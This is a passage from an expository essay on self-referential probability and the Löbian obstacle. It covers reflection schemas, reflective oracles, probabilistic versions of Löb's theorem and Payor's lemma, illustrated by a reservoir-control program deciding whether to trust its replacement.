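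She also restates the self-knowledge principle: if it is true that P(φ) ≥ a, then the agent is certain that P(φ) ≥ a. Here "it is true that" applies only to sentences the process has made true. The principle therefore requires nothing about G, and it is consistent with the rest of the theory.

The construction gives up part of coherence too. A coherent function gives "G or not G" probability 1, but here that sentence also has the range 0 to 1, because neither G nor "not G" has a value. Most other sentences keep precise probabilities. Bowen (2021) reaches a similar view in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* by asking what attitude is rational. She argues that an agent should suspend judgment about what she calls the Probabilistic Liar.

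A range from 0 to 1 is an honest answer for the old program, but it doesn't help the program decide whether to keep control or hand it over. The expected flood damage could be anywhere from zero to the full amount, so the program would need another rule to choose.

### What the axioms cannot include

A different line of work keeps classical logic and gives every sentence a single number. Logicians call probability type-free if it applies to sentences that themselves mention probability. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, set out a basic system with the usual laws of probability and a rule called Necessitation, which allows anyone who has proved φ to infer that P(φ) = 1. The system is consistent, and all its theorems are true on a standard interpretation. It tolerates very little self-knowledge as an extra axiom, even if the axiom is only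 about certainty:

if P(φ) = 1, then P("P(φ) = 1") = 1.

To see why, take a sentence L that is equivalent to P(L) < 1.

1. Suppose P(L) = 1. By the axiom, the agent is certain that P(L) = 1, which is equivalent to not-L. So it is certain of both L and not-L, which the laws of probability rule out.
2. Therefore P(L) < 1. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
3. By Necessitation, P(L) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

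The argument relies on applying Necessitation to results that use the new axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't rule out an agent that in fact satisfies the condition. Such an agent can't use the condition as a principle in its reasoning. They also show that the agent cannot have the axiom "if P(φ) < 1, the agent is certain that P(φ) < 1". It can consistently have the converse of the first axiom: if it is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ.

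Another of their results resembles the Löbian obstacle. No consistent system S that extends the basic one can prove "if S proves φ, then P(φ) = 1" for every φ. Suppose S could, and let D be a sentence equivalent to the negation of "if S proves D, then P(D) = 1". S then proves not-D, so by Necessitation it proves P(D) = 0. S can then use the assumption to prove that it does not prove D. But a system that proves there is something it cannot prove has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem S is inconsistent. Necessitation therefore yields certainty about each theorem once someone has proved it, but the agent cannot establish in advance that it will be certain of whatever S proves, including whatever a successor proves using S.

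Deference to one's own probabilities also fails as an axiom. Van Fraassen called the principle P(φ | P(φ) = a) = a uncontroversial. It says that, on the supposition that one's probability for φ is a, one should give φ probability a. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this principle is inconsistent with their basic system. Deferring to later credences removes the outright contradiction, but an agent whose later credences will equal its present ones cannot be certain that they will. Schechter (2024), in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a related paradox about rational credence from a much weaker deference principle, so slightly weakening the principle is unlikely to solve the problem.

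The last standard law to be given up is countable additivity, which concerns infinite collections. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. Adding this law keeps the system consistent but makes it ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that the number doesn't have it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend the version without the law. Campbell-Moore's ranges can satisfy a version of countable additivity, which is an advantage of her approach.

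### An oracle that answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace sentences with programs and make some answers random. Their programs can toss coins and can put questions to an oracle O, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle satisfies two conditions:

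- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1 (yes).
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0 (no).

When the probability is exactly p, O may answer 1 or 0 with any frequency, independently each time.

The program that corresponds to G queries O about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of O's answer. Let q be the probability that O answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, then 1 − q would be above 1/2, so O would have to answer 1 every time, and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, O would have to answer 0 every time, and q would be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability 1/2, and the program also outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

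This does not give G a truth value. If P(G) were exactly 1/2, G would be false, and an agent that knew this would give it probability 0. The program can't use that fact because it can't detect it. O's answers reliably show that the program's probability of outputting 1 is between 0.49 and 0.51, and further questions can narrow that range arbitrarily, but no single answer shows that the probability is exactly 1/2. The program therefore lacks exact knowledge of its own probability, but only at the threshold.

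Fallenstein and colleagues show that one oracle can meet the conditions for all programs at once. They consider guesses that specify how often O answers 1 to each question and how often each program outputs 1. The rules assign each guess a set of permitted corrections. These sets have no gaps, because O may answer 1 with any frequency when a program's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold in the question. An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions then guarantees that some guess is among its own corrections, and that guess describes a reflective oracle.

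### Agents that consult the same oracle

Two programs that predict each other by running each other's code never finish, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. With a reflective oracle, neither has to run the other. Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and u(0) and u(1) are the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, that result when a model of the world runs with each action. The model may contain other agents and may be random. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

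(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

and the agent takes whichever action O gives as its answer when asked whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If action 0 earns $20, worth 0.8, and action 1 earns $15, worth 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4. O answers 0, and the agent takes the $20. In general, the agent always maximises expected utility, and it always finishes, because it asks only one question.

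The other agents in the model can work the same way. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Two players who could predict each other with certainty would produce a contradiction, because the one who was going to lose would switch. When both consult the same reflective oracle, each shows heads with probability 1/2 and can correctly assign that probability to the other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

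Agents who don't know each other's programs have to learn to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to do this if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to find a broad set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the strategies available to programs with a reflective oracle form such a set, which includes every computable strategy.

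Wyeth and colleagues build on a 2016 conference paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which first used reflective oracles for this purpose. They say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, because it concentrated on players who do not know the game's rules. Those players use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. The new paper covers both players who know the rules and players who do not. In both cases, play approaches an equilibrium in which no one could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

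### What the oracle offers a maker

When an old program and its replacement use the same reflective oracle, the replacement doesn't need weaker axioms than the old program. The old program can reason about a replacement that reasons about the old program, and both can use the full oracle. If action 1 is "hand over the gates" and the model of the world contains the replacement's code, the old program can compare the expected results of handing over the gates and keeping control. If the replacement asks the oracle whether it will open the gates and then does the opposite, the old program can correctly assign probability 1/2 to the replacement opening the gates.

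But here the old program is trusting a successor that knows no more than it does. Each well-chosen question to the oracle halves the interval in which a probability can lie, so with ten questions the old program can find the chance that the replacement opens the gates to within about a thousandth, however long the replacement's own computation takes. The old program can therefore predict the replacement's particular actions, which the Vingean principle assumes it cannot do. The replacement's extra computing time gives it no advantage, because both programs can get the same answers from the oracle immediately. A successor with a stronger oracle could be more powerful, but the old oracle's guarantees cover only programs that use it.

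The two programs also have to share the same oracle, since the conditions don't always determine its answers. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the answer. One reflective oracle always answers 1, another always answers 0, and a third answers at random, and each is correct about the program that consults it. If the old program used the first and the replacement used the second, the old program would be certain of an output that the replacement never gives.

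Real programs have no oracle and can at best approximate one. The 2016 paper proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer frequency that converges to the right value. However, the program has no way to determine how close its current guess is. After an hour of such guesses about the replacement, the old program would have an estimate of the chance that the gates open, but no bound on the estimate's error.

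## A probability function that knows its own values approximately

Two years before the paper on reflective oracles, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to handle the self-referential sentences directly. Their *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) keeps classical logic, coherence and a single number for every sentence. It weakens only the assumption that the probability function knows its own values exactly, and does so by less than any positive fraction. Yudkowsky recounts in his announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the four proved that one version after another could not work. A version that might work emerged a day after the workshop was due to end.

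### Tarski's theorem

An agent might like to approve its successor with the single sentence "everything the successor accepts is true". To write it, the agent needs a truth predicate, which is a formula True(x) such that

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of the agent's own language. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives an exact statement. Take any structure in which the axioms of PA hold. No formula θ(x) of arithmetic is such that, for every sentence φ, θ(⌜φ⌝) holds in the structure exactly when φ does.

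The proof formalizes the liar paradox. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence G is equivalent to not-True(⌜G⌝). A truth predicate would also make G equivalent to True(⌜G⌝), so G would be equivalent to its own negation.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which quotes the 2013 paper, mentions the two standard responses, which are to use a hierarchy of languages or to leave some sentences without a truth value. Christiano and colleagues object to the second because nothing limits how many sentences are left undefined, and many of the sentences that matter for self-reference are.

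Tarski's theorem still applies to some probability functions. If a probability function gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, then "x has probability 1" works as a truth predicate for arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses this to show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function. Christiano and colleagues require less of their function, which need only give probability 1 to statements its axioms prove. They also add a new symbol for it to the language instead of defining it with the existing symbols.

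### The probabilistic reflection schema

Let T be a consistent theory, such as PA or ZFC, in a language L, and let L′ be L with an extra symbol P. The function ℙ assigns a number to each sentence of L′ and represents the agent's actual probabilities. Sentences that contain P represent what the agent believes about those probabilities.

Coherence alone does little to connect the two. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a detailed commentary on the paper, points out that a coherent ℙ could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1". To rule this out, Christiano and colleagues impose the probabilistic reflection schema. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

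if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the agent gives "the valley floods" probability 0.3, it must be certain that its probability is between 0.29 and 0.31, and also that it is between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Because the schema's inequalities are strict, every interval they describe around 0.3 contains other numbers, so the agent never has to be certain that the value is exactly 0.3. If it had to be certain of exact values, the contradiction from the previous section would return.

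A kind of converse follows:

if ℙ(a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

If ℙ(φ) were below a, the schema would make the agent certain that P(φ) is below a, so the agent would assign probability 0 to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b". The same argument applies if ℙ(φ) is above b. So if the agent assigns positive probability to "0.2 ≤ P(φ) ≤ 0.4", for example, then ℙ(φ) is in that range.

### "My probability is below 0.5"

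Take the sentence G that is equivalent to P(G) < 0.5.

1. If ℙ(G) < 0.5, the schema gives ℙ(P(G) < 0.5) = 1. By the equivalence, ℙ(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If ℙ(G) > 0.5, the schema gives ℙ(P(G) > 0.5) = 1. Then ℙ(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So ℙ(G) = 0.5.

Assigning G probability 0.5 leads to no contradiction. The schema makes the agent certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within every narrower interval around 0.5, but leaves open whether P(G) is below 0.5. Since G is equivalent to P(G) < 0.5, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to P(G) being slightly below 0.5 and probability 0.5 to its being 0.5 or slightly above. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the same example with 30%, where the agent is about 30% confident that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and 70% confident that it is slightly over.

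A coherent function corresponds to a probability distribution over complete theories. The *Walkthrough* describes how to draw one of these theories at random. The procedure goes through all the sentences of L′ in order. Whenever the sentences already accepted leave one open, it accepts that sentence with the probability ℙ gives it conditional on them, and otherwise accepts its negation. The finished theory contains φ with probability ℙ(φ). In half of the theories drawn this way, P(G) is just below 0.5.

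The agent can even be certain of something false about itself. If H is equivalent to P(H) < 1, then ℙ(H) must be 1, because the schema would raise any lower value to 1. The agent is therefore certain that its probability for H is less than 1. A commenter on the announcement pointed this out, and the reply was that the agent can be mistaken about itself by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than every positive fraction. The ordinary whole numbers and their fractions contain no such amount, so every function of this kind gives them probability 0, as *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* finds.

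Suppose the replacement program at the reservoir opens the gates only if it looks up a value below 0.5 for ℙ(O), where O is the claim that it will open them. The old program would give O probability 0.5. If the replacement looks up exactly 0.5, the gates stay shut. Someone who knew ℙ(O) could predict this with certainty, but the old program cannot, because it is unsure whether its own value is below 0.5. It has a coherent number for calculating expected flood damage, which Campbell-Moore's range from 0 to 1 does not provide, but the number is no better as a forecast than a coin toss.

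### Why such a function exists

The schema forced a particular value for G, but a single function has to satisfy the schema for all of the infinitely many sentences in L′, many of which are about the probabilities of other sentences. Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that such a function exists.

Let A be the set of all coherent functions on L′ that give every axiom of T probability 1. Each function is a point in a space with one dimension for every sentence, and its coordinates are the probabilities it assigns to those sentences. A is convex, meaning that any mixture of two functions in A is also in A. It is also compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of functions in A has a subsequence that converges to a function in A.

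For any function ℙ in A, the reflection axioms are all the sentences "a < P(φ) < b" that are true when P stands for ℙ. Let f(ℙ) be the set of functions in A that give every one of these axioms probability 1. These functions describe ℙ correctly, though they may misdescribe themselves. The schema holds for ℙ if ℙ belongs to f(ℙ).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in the same infinite-dimensional form that later served for reflective oracles, guarantees such a function if f meets three conditions:

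- **f(ℙ) is never empty.** Take a model of T, which is a structure in which its axioms hold, and interpret the symbol P as the function ℙ. The function that gives probability 1 to whatever is then true, and 0 to everything else, describes ℙ correctly.
- **f(ℙ) is convex.** If two functions are both certain of the reflection axioms for ℙ, so is any mixture of them.
- **f has a closed graph.** Suppose a sequence of functions ℙₙ converges to ℙ, and functions ℚₙ that describe them correctly converge to ℚ. Then ℚ must describe ℙ correctly.

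The third condition is the reason the inequalities are strict. If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙₙ(φ) also lies between a and b from some point on, because it comes arbitrarily close to ℙ(φ). From then on ℚₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and so does the limit ℚ. With "≤" in place of "<" this can fail, since ℙ(φ) might equal a while every ℙₙ(φ) is slightly smaller. A commenter asked about closed intervals, which include their endpoints, and was told that the group had tried them a fair bit without success. Closed intervals can't work for the schema as a whole, because setting a = b would require certainty about exact values.

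The sentence G shows how the fixed point arises. Every function that describes ℙ correctly gives G probability 1 if ℙ gives it less than 0.5, and probability 0 if ℙ gives it more than 0.5. If ℙ gives G exactly 0.5, a correct description doesn't determine which side of 0.5 P(G) is on, so the functions in f(ℙ) can give G any probability from 0 to 1, including the 0.5 that ℙ gives it.

The first condition relied on T not mentioning P. That would seriously restrict the old program, because its knowledge of the replacement's code includes "the gates open if and only if P(O) < 0.5", which mentions P. Another commenter proposed allowing axioms that mention P as long as they are consistent with a correct description of any coherent function, and the reply was that this seemed to work. The axiom about the gates passes this test because the gates can open or stay shut to match any value of P(O). An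 axiom that fixed P(O) at 0.3 would fail it.

### Is the schema trivial?

Readers of the draft suspected that the schema was a weak constraint. One noticed that the main theorem covered only sentences of the original language L, so it did not constrain the values ℙ gave to sentences containing P, and a function with only the values 0 and 1 could satisfy it. The reply was that the theorem as stated was indeed trivial, but only because a prime mark was missing. The proof covered L′, where a function with only the values 0 and 1 fails because it has no acceptable value for G.

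A second commenter asked what prevented ℙ from giving probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" for every φ, a and b. The schema only requires the agent to be certain of some sentences, so an agent that was certain of all these sentences would never violate it. Coherence prevents this, because a coherent agent cannot be certain both that P(φ) is below 0.4 and that it is above 0.6.

This commenter still disliked the one-way arrow, which lets the agent accept some false strict inequalities, as it does with H. The commenter also wanted a matching principle leading from the agent's beliefs about its probabilities back to the actual ones. The converse above is such a principle, but with "≤" in place of the schema's "<". The reply compared this to programming, where one should never rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. I find no remaining triviality here, because the objections were to the wording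 of the draft, and the schema for L′ does rule out functions that are wrong about their own values by any measurable amount.

### What the agent cannot believe about itself

The schema is true of ℙ, but it is not among the sentences to which ℙ gives probability 1. Its first half, "a < ℙ(φ) < b", mentions the function ℙ, which only someone outside the system can refer to. To state the schema in L′, one has to write P in both places:

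for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Call this the internal schema, and let C be the sentence "P is coherent and satisfies the internal schema". A later result shows that if ℙ is coherent and satisfies the original schema, then ℙ(C) = 0. If the agent could give C some positive probability, even without being certain of it, it could reason with C as an additional premise, and perhaps repeat the process to gain more power to reason about itself.

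The proof uses H, the sentence equivalent to P(H) < 1.

1. Suppose C is true and P(H) < 1. By the internal schema, P("P(H) < 1") = 1. Since P is coherent and "P(H) < 1" is equivalent to H, it follows that P(H) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. So if C is true, P(H) = 1, and therefore H is false.
3. C and H thus exclude each other, so ℙ(H) ≤ 1 − ℙ(C).
4. If ℙ(C) were positive, ℙ(H) would be less than 1. The original schema would then give ℙ(P(H) < 1) = 1, which means that ℙ(H) = 1. This contradicts step 3.

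The argument needs all of its assumptions. The researchers who found it also reported that a coherent function can satisfy the original schema and assign probability 1 to its own coherence. They reported that another coherent function can assign probability 1 to both its own coherence and the internal schema, if it does not have to satisfy the original schema. They had not yet written up either proof.

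### Reasoning about a copy

Suppose the replacement at the reservoir is a copy of the old program that uses the same function ℙ. The old program can't work out every belief the copy will have, so it would be useful to the old program to rely on the internal schema, the general statement that whatever the copy believes, it will know approximately what it believes. But the old program assigns probability 0 to the copy both being coherent and satisfying the schema, although the copy does both. So if the old program is certain that the copy is coherent, it must also be certain that the copy violates the schema in at least one case.

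In one respect this is worse than the Löbian obstacle. A proof-based agent with true axioms cannot prove that its copy is sound, but it doesn't prove that the copy is unsound either. The probabilistic agent is certain of a falsehood, and it can't correct the error from experience, since updating by Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of 0.

An agent's opinion of its own reasoning matters most when it is choosing a successor, since at other times it may act on its beliefs whatever it thinks of their source. A participant in the 2013 discussion gave the example of a machine that maximises expected utility according to the judgments of a component. If the component outputs that it is unreliable, the machine will go on using it, because that is how the machine works, but the same output will lead the machine to try to replace itself with one that has a different component.

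The falsehood may still be harmless in practice. In the case of H, the internal schema fails only because P(H) is infinitesimally below 1, and no decision about the gates depends on such a difference. This suggests a version with some slack, for a small positive number ε:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε") > 1 − ε.

For any particular φ, a and b, the agent is certain of this. If it were not, it would give positive probability to "a < P(φ) < b" together with the failure of the conclusion. By the converse of the original schema, ℙ(φ) would then be at least a and at most b, and so strictly between a − ε and b + ε. The original schema would make the agent certain of that wider claim. Applying the schema again would make the agent certain that its probability for the wider claim exceeds 1 − ε. The failure would then have probability 0, which contradicts the assumption that its probability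 is positive.

This covers any finite list of beliefs that the old program might check in its copy. The Vingean principle requires a single statement about every φ, which the argument does not provide, because an agent can be certain of each case without being certain of the generalisation. Researchers who discussed the slack version recalled an argument by Christiano that the general statement is impossible when ε is small enough, but they were unsure whether it ruled out exactly this principle or only a slightly stronger one. If it does rule out this principle, the old program can trust its copy's self-knowledge only on the specific questions it checks.

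### What was still missing in 2013

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* called the result a possible triumph over Tarski's theorem but warned that it did not remove the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that before anyone could claim to have removed it, they would need a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and no program can compute a coherent function anyway. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later aimed for a function that a program can approach through successive guesses. It starts from the fact that the axioms for a coherent, reflective P are consistent. Fallenstein's argument shows that any complete theory containing these axioms yields a suitable ℙ if we replace each value of P in that theory with the real number infinitesimally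 close to it. If the guesses converge without a known error bound, the old program would be no better off than with an approximate oracle. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues, by contrast, are computable and also assign probabilities to claims about their own probabilities.

A commenter found a problem with the worked example. Let K be equivalent to P(K) < 0.1, so that ℙ(K) = 0.1. Action A pays $10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, while action B pays $5 for certain. A is worth $9 on average, but an agent that evaluates each action by the payoff it expects conditional on taking that action can still choose B. The commenter described a coherent function that satisfies the schema and leads to this choice. The function gives "the agent takes A" probability 0, so P("the agent takes A") can be infinitesimal. The agent estimates the chance of K given A by dividing one infinitesimal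 by another, and the schema doesn't constrain the result. If the ratio is above 1/2, the agent expects less than $5 from A, so it takes B, and its belief that it would never take A is correct.

Another participant had run into similar problems and saw no easy fix. It would not help to require the schema to hold on the supposition that the agent takes A, because the agent's calculation would favour B on that supposition too. The participant suggested the agent could instead estimate each action's payoff directly, without conditioning on its own choice, and expected several such agents playing a game to reach a Nash equilibrium.

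## Whether Löb's theorem holds for probabilities

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, drawing on results from a MIRI workshop, considered whether an agent with such a probability function would still face the Löbian obstacle. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, he observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

To state a probabilistic version of the theorem, Armstrong replaced "φ is provable" with "φ has probability at least 1 − a", where a is less than 1. Let T be the agent's axioms, in a language with the symbol P for its own probabilities. The theorem would then be:

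If T ⊢ (P(φ) ≥ 1 − a) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, an agent could prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true" only when it could already prove φ, so it would gain nothing by switching from proof to probability.

### Löb's proof with a margin of error

Löb's proof relies on the three derivability conditions. In the probabilistic versions, a, b and c are positive numbers that can be as small as one likes:

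- (D1) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ P(φ) ≥ 1 − a.
- (D2) T proves that if P(φ → ψ) ≥ 1 − a and P(φ) ≥ 1 − b, then P(ψ) ≥ 1 − a − b.
- (D3) T proves that if P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, then P("P(φ) ≥ 1 − a − b") ≥ 1 − c.

D2 follows from the laws of probability, because ψ can be false only if φ or the implication is false. D3 expresses approximate self-knowledge. An agent that gives φ a probability of at least 96% must be nearly sure that it gives φ at least 95%, but it need not be sure that it gives φ at least 96%.

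Now assume that T ⊢ P(φ) ≥ 0.9 → φ, and follow Löb's proof.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (P(ψ) ≥ 0.95 → φ).
2. By D1, T proves that the left-to-right half of this equivalence has probability at least 0.99.
3. Apply D2 twice. T proves that if P(ψ) ≥ 0.96 and P("P(ψ) ≥ 0.95") ≥ 0.99, then P(φ) ≥ 0.94.
4. By D3, T proves that if P(ψ) ≥ 0.96, then P("P(ψ) ≥ 0.95") ≥ 0.99.
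5. Steps 3 and 4 give T ⊢ P(ψ) ≥ 0.96 → P(φ) ≥ 0.94.
6. By the assumption, T ⊢ P(ψ) ≥ 0.96 → φ.

In the original proof, the sentence reached at this point was equivalent to ψ, so T had proved ψ. Here ψ is equivalent to "if P(ψ) ≥ 0.95, then φ", but step 6 doesn't cover the case where P(ψ) is at least 0.95 but below 0.96. The width of this gap is the margin b in D3, so a smaller b narrows the gap but never closes it. If b could be exactly 0, T would prove ψ, then P(ψ) ≥ 0.95 by D1, and then φ.

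D3 can hold for T at each particular positive b. But T must not be able to combine these cases into the single belief that P(φ) ≥ 1 − a − b for every positive b, because that is equivalent to P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, which removes the margin.

Changing the conditions is also an option for agents that don't use probabilities. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to inconsistency through Löb's theorem, and proposes two modified logics that avoid the inconsistency.

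### A counterexample

Armstrong also had a counterexample, which matters because the failure of one proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. Suppose T can prove, for every sentence, that the probabilities of the sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

1. T proves not-F, so by D1 it proves P(not-F) ≥ 0.99.
2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so T proves P(F) ≤ 0.01.
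3. T has therefore refuted "P(F) ≥ 0.9".
4. A false statement implies every statement, so T ⊢ P(F) ≥ 0.9 → F.

By the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, T would have to prove F, but T proves not-F, so it cannot also prove F if it is consistent. The argument works for any threshold above 0, and also if T knows only that the two probabilities add up to something arbitrarily close to 1. It also shows that an agent with this knowledge needs the margin in D3, because with b = 0 Löb's proof would succeed and T would prove that 0 = 1.

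*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) explains informally why Löb's theorem could not hold for probabilities. You can think that your belief about a claim is very probably accurate without thinking that the claim is probable, particularly if you are confident that the claim is false.

Step 2 is compatible with Gödel's second theorem. In step 2, T proves that its own probability for 0 = 1 is low, whereas T's consistency is the claim that no proof of 0 = 1 exists. To derive consistency from step 2, T would also need to prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.99". Like Necessitation, D1 applies only once T has proved a sentence, so it doesn't supply this conditional in advance, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent T cannot prove it. Step 2 also isn't evidence that T is consistent, since an inconsistent T would prove every sentence, including step 2.

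Armstrong left one case open, in which T proves "if P(φ) > 0, then φ". He assumed that T could show P(F) to be below any given positive number, but not that it is exactly 0, so the counterexample didn't cover this case. He thought a Löb's theorem limited to this case would do little harm. If P is only an approximation, "P(φ) > 0" is almost always true, and an agent that can derive φ from it has nearly proved φ. In the system of Cieśliński and colleagues, however, theorems have probability exactly 1, so T proves P(F) = 0 and the counterexample applies here too.

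### "I am probably true"

The probabilistic counterpart of Henkin's sentence, "I am provable", is a truth-teller, a sentence G equivalent to P(G) > 0.5. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, Maurmann (2014) aimed to prove a version of Löb's theorem that would settle such sentences for the function ℙ of Christiano and colleagues.

The reflection schema leaves three possibilities. If ℙ(G) is above 0.5, the agent is certain that P(G) > 0.5, so ℙ(G) = 1. If ℙ(G) is below 0.5, the agent is certain that P(G) < 0.5, so ℙ(G) = 0. Otherwise ℙ(G) is exactly 0.5. The sentence "my probability is below 0.5" pushed its probability towards 0.5, whereas G pushes its probability towards 0 or 1.

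A replacement that opens the gates only when the old program forecasts that it will open them is one such case. Like Caie's rule, the schema doesn't favour either self-fulfilling forecast.

Maurmann's attempted proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1", where θ can be any sentence.

1. Suppose ℙ(L) > 0. The schema makes the agent certain that P(L) > 0.
2. The agent gives L positive probability and is certain of its condition, so it gives "P(θ) = 1" positive probability.
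3. By the converse of the schema, ℙ(θ) = 1.

So if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1. L is the same statement about P, but the agent still cannot conclude that L is true. L is equivalent to "P(L) = 0 or P(θ) = 1", which requires exact values, and the schema makes the agent certain only of strict inequalities. If θ is "the valley floods" and the agent assigns it a probability of 30%, the three steps imply that ℙ(L) = 0. The agent is then certain that L is false, even though L describes ℙ correctly.

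Exchanging > and ≥ doesn't fix the proof. Step 1 requires a strict inequality in the condition of L, but the agent could recognise L as true only if the inequality were not strict. Maurmann notes that one can switch between the two by giving up a little precision, but Löb's argument fails with even a small loss. The same loss blocked the proof from D1, D2 and D3.

### Removing the obstacle and proving trust

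A commenter asked Armstrong whether designing a self-modifying agent would be another very hard problem once the Löbian obstacle was gone. Armstrong replied that it was pretty much done. He said an agent could trust its future copies probabilistically, without weakening its axioms at each step, if someone found a P that was both defined and computable. He added that finding one was not trivial.

The counterexample supports less than this. The agent can prove "if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then F" only because it already knows that P(F) is low. This is like trusting an adviser not to mislead you about whether 0 = 1. The old program needs to trust its replacement on questions where it can't predict the replacement's conclusions.

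The soundness schema covered such questions, but its probabilistic counterpart, "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" for every φ, is inconsistent with D1. Let M be a sentence equivalent to P(M) < 0.9. If P(M) ≥ 0.9, the schema gives M, which implies P(M) < 0.9. So T proves P(M) < 0.9, and therefore proves M. By D1, T then proves P(M) ≥ 0.9, a contradiction. Löb's theorem fails for some sentences, but an agent still cannot have the schema for every sentence.

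A sensible agent wouldn't want this schema anyway, because some claims with a probability of 90% are false. A more useful guarantee would be that about nine in ten of the replacement's 90% forecasts come true, but Armstrong's argument doesn't imply this. The old program could satisfy D1, D2 and D3 and still expect only four in ten of them to come true, perhaps because the replacement's rainfall model is bad.

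Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that Armstrong did not provide a positive tiling result. By their definition, one agent trusts another if, when given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other agent. Whether it trusts the other agent therefore depends on which modifications are available. Showing that no contradiction arises is not enough to prove trust in this sense, because the proof has to compare the expected results of modifying the successor with those of leaving it alone.

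### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem also lets programs cooperate in a way that probabilistic agents lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that reason about each other's behaviour before they choose. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Let E be "both FairBots cooperate". If E is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and E is true. This argument can itself be formalised, so □E → E is provable. By Löb's theorem, E is then provable, and they cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

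In 2023 Andrew Critch, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, published another route to this result, based on a lemma by James Payor:

If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof takes six steps:

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x), because this is true whatever x is.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by the original D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. T ⊢ □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1.
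6. T ⊢ x, from steps 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't use D3, the condition that needed a margin of error, or a specially constructed sentence like ψ.

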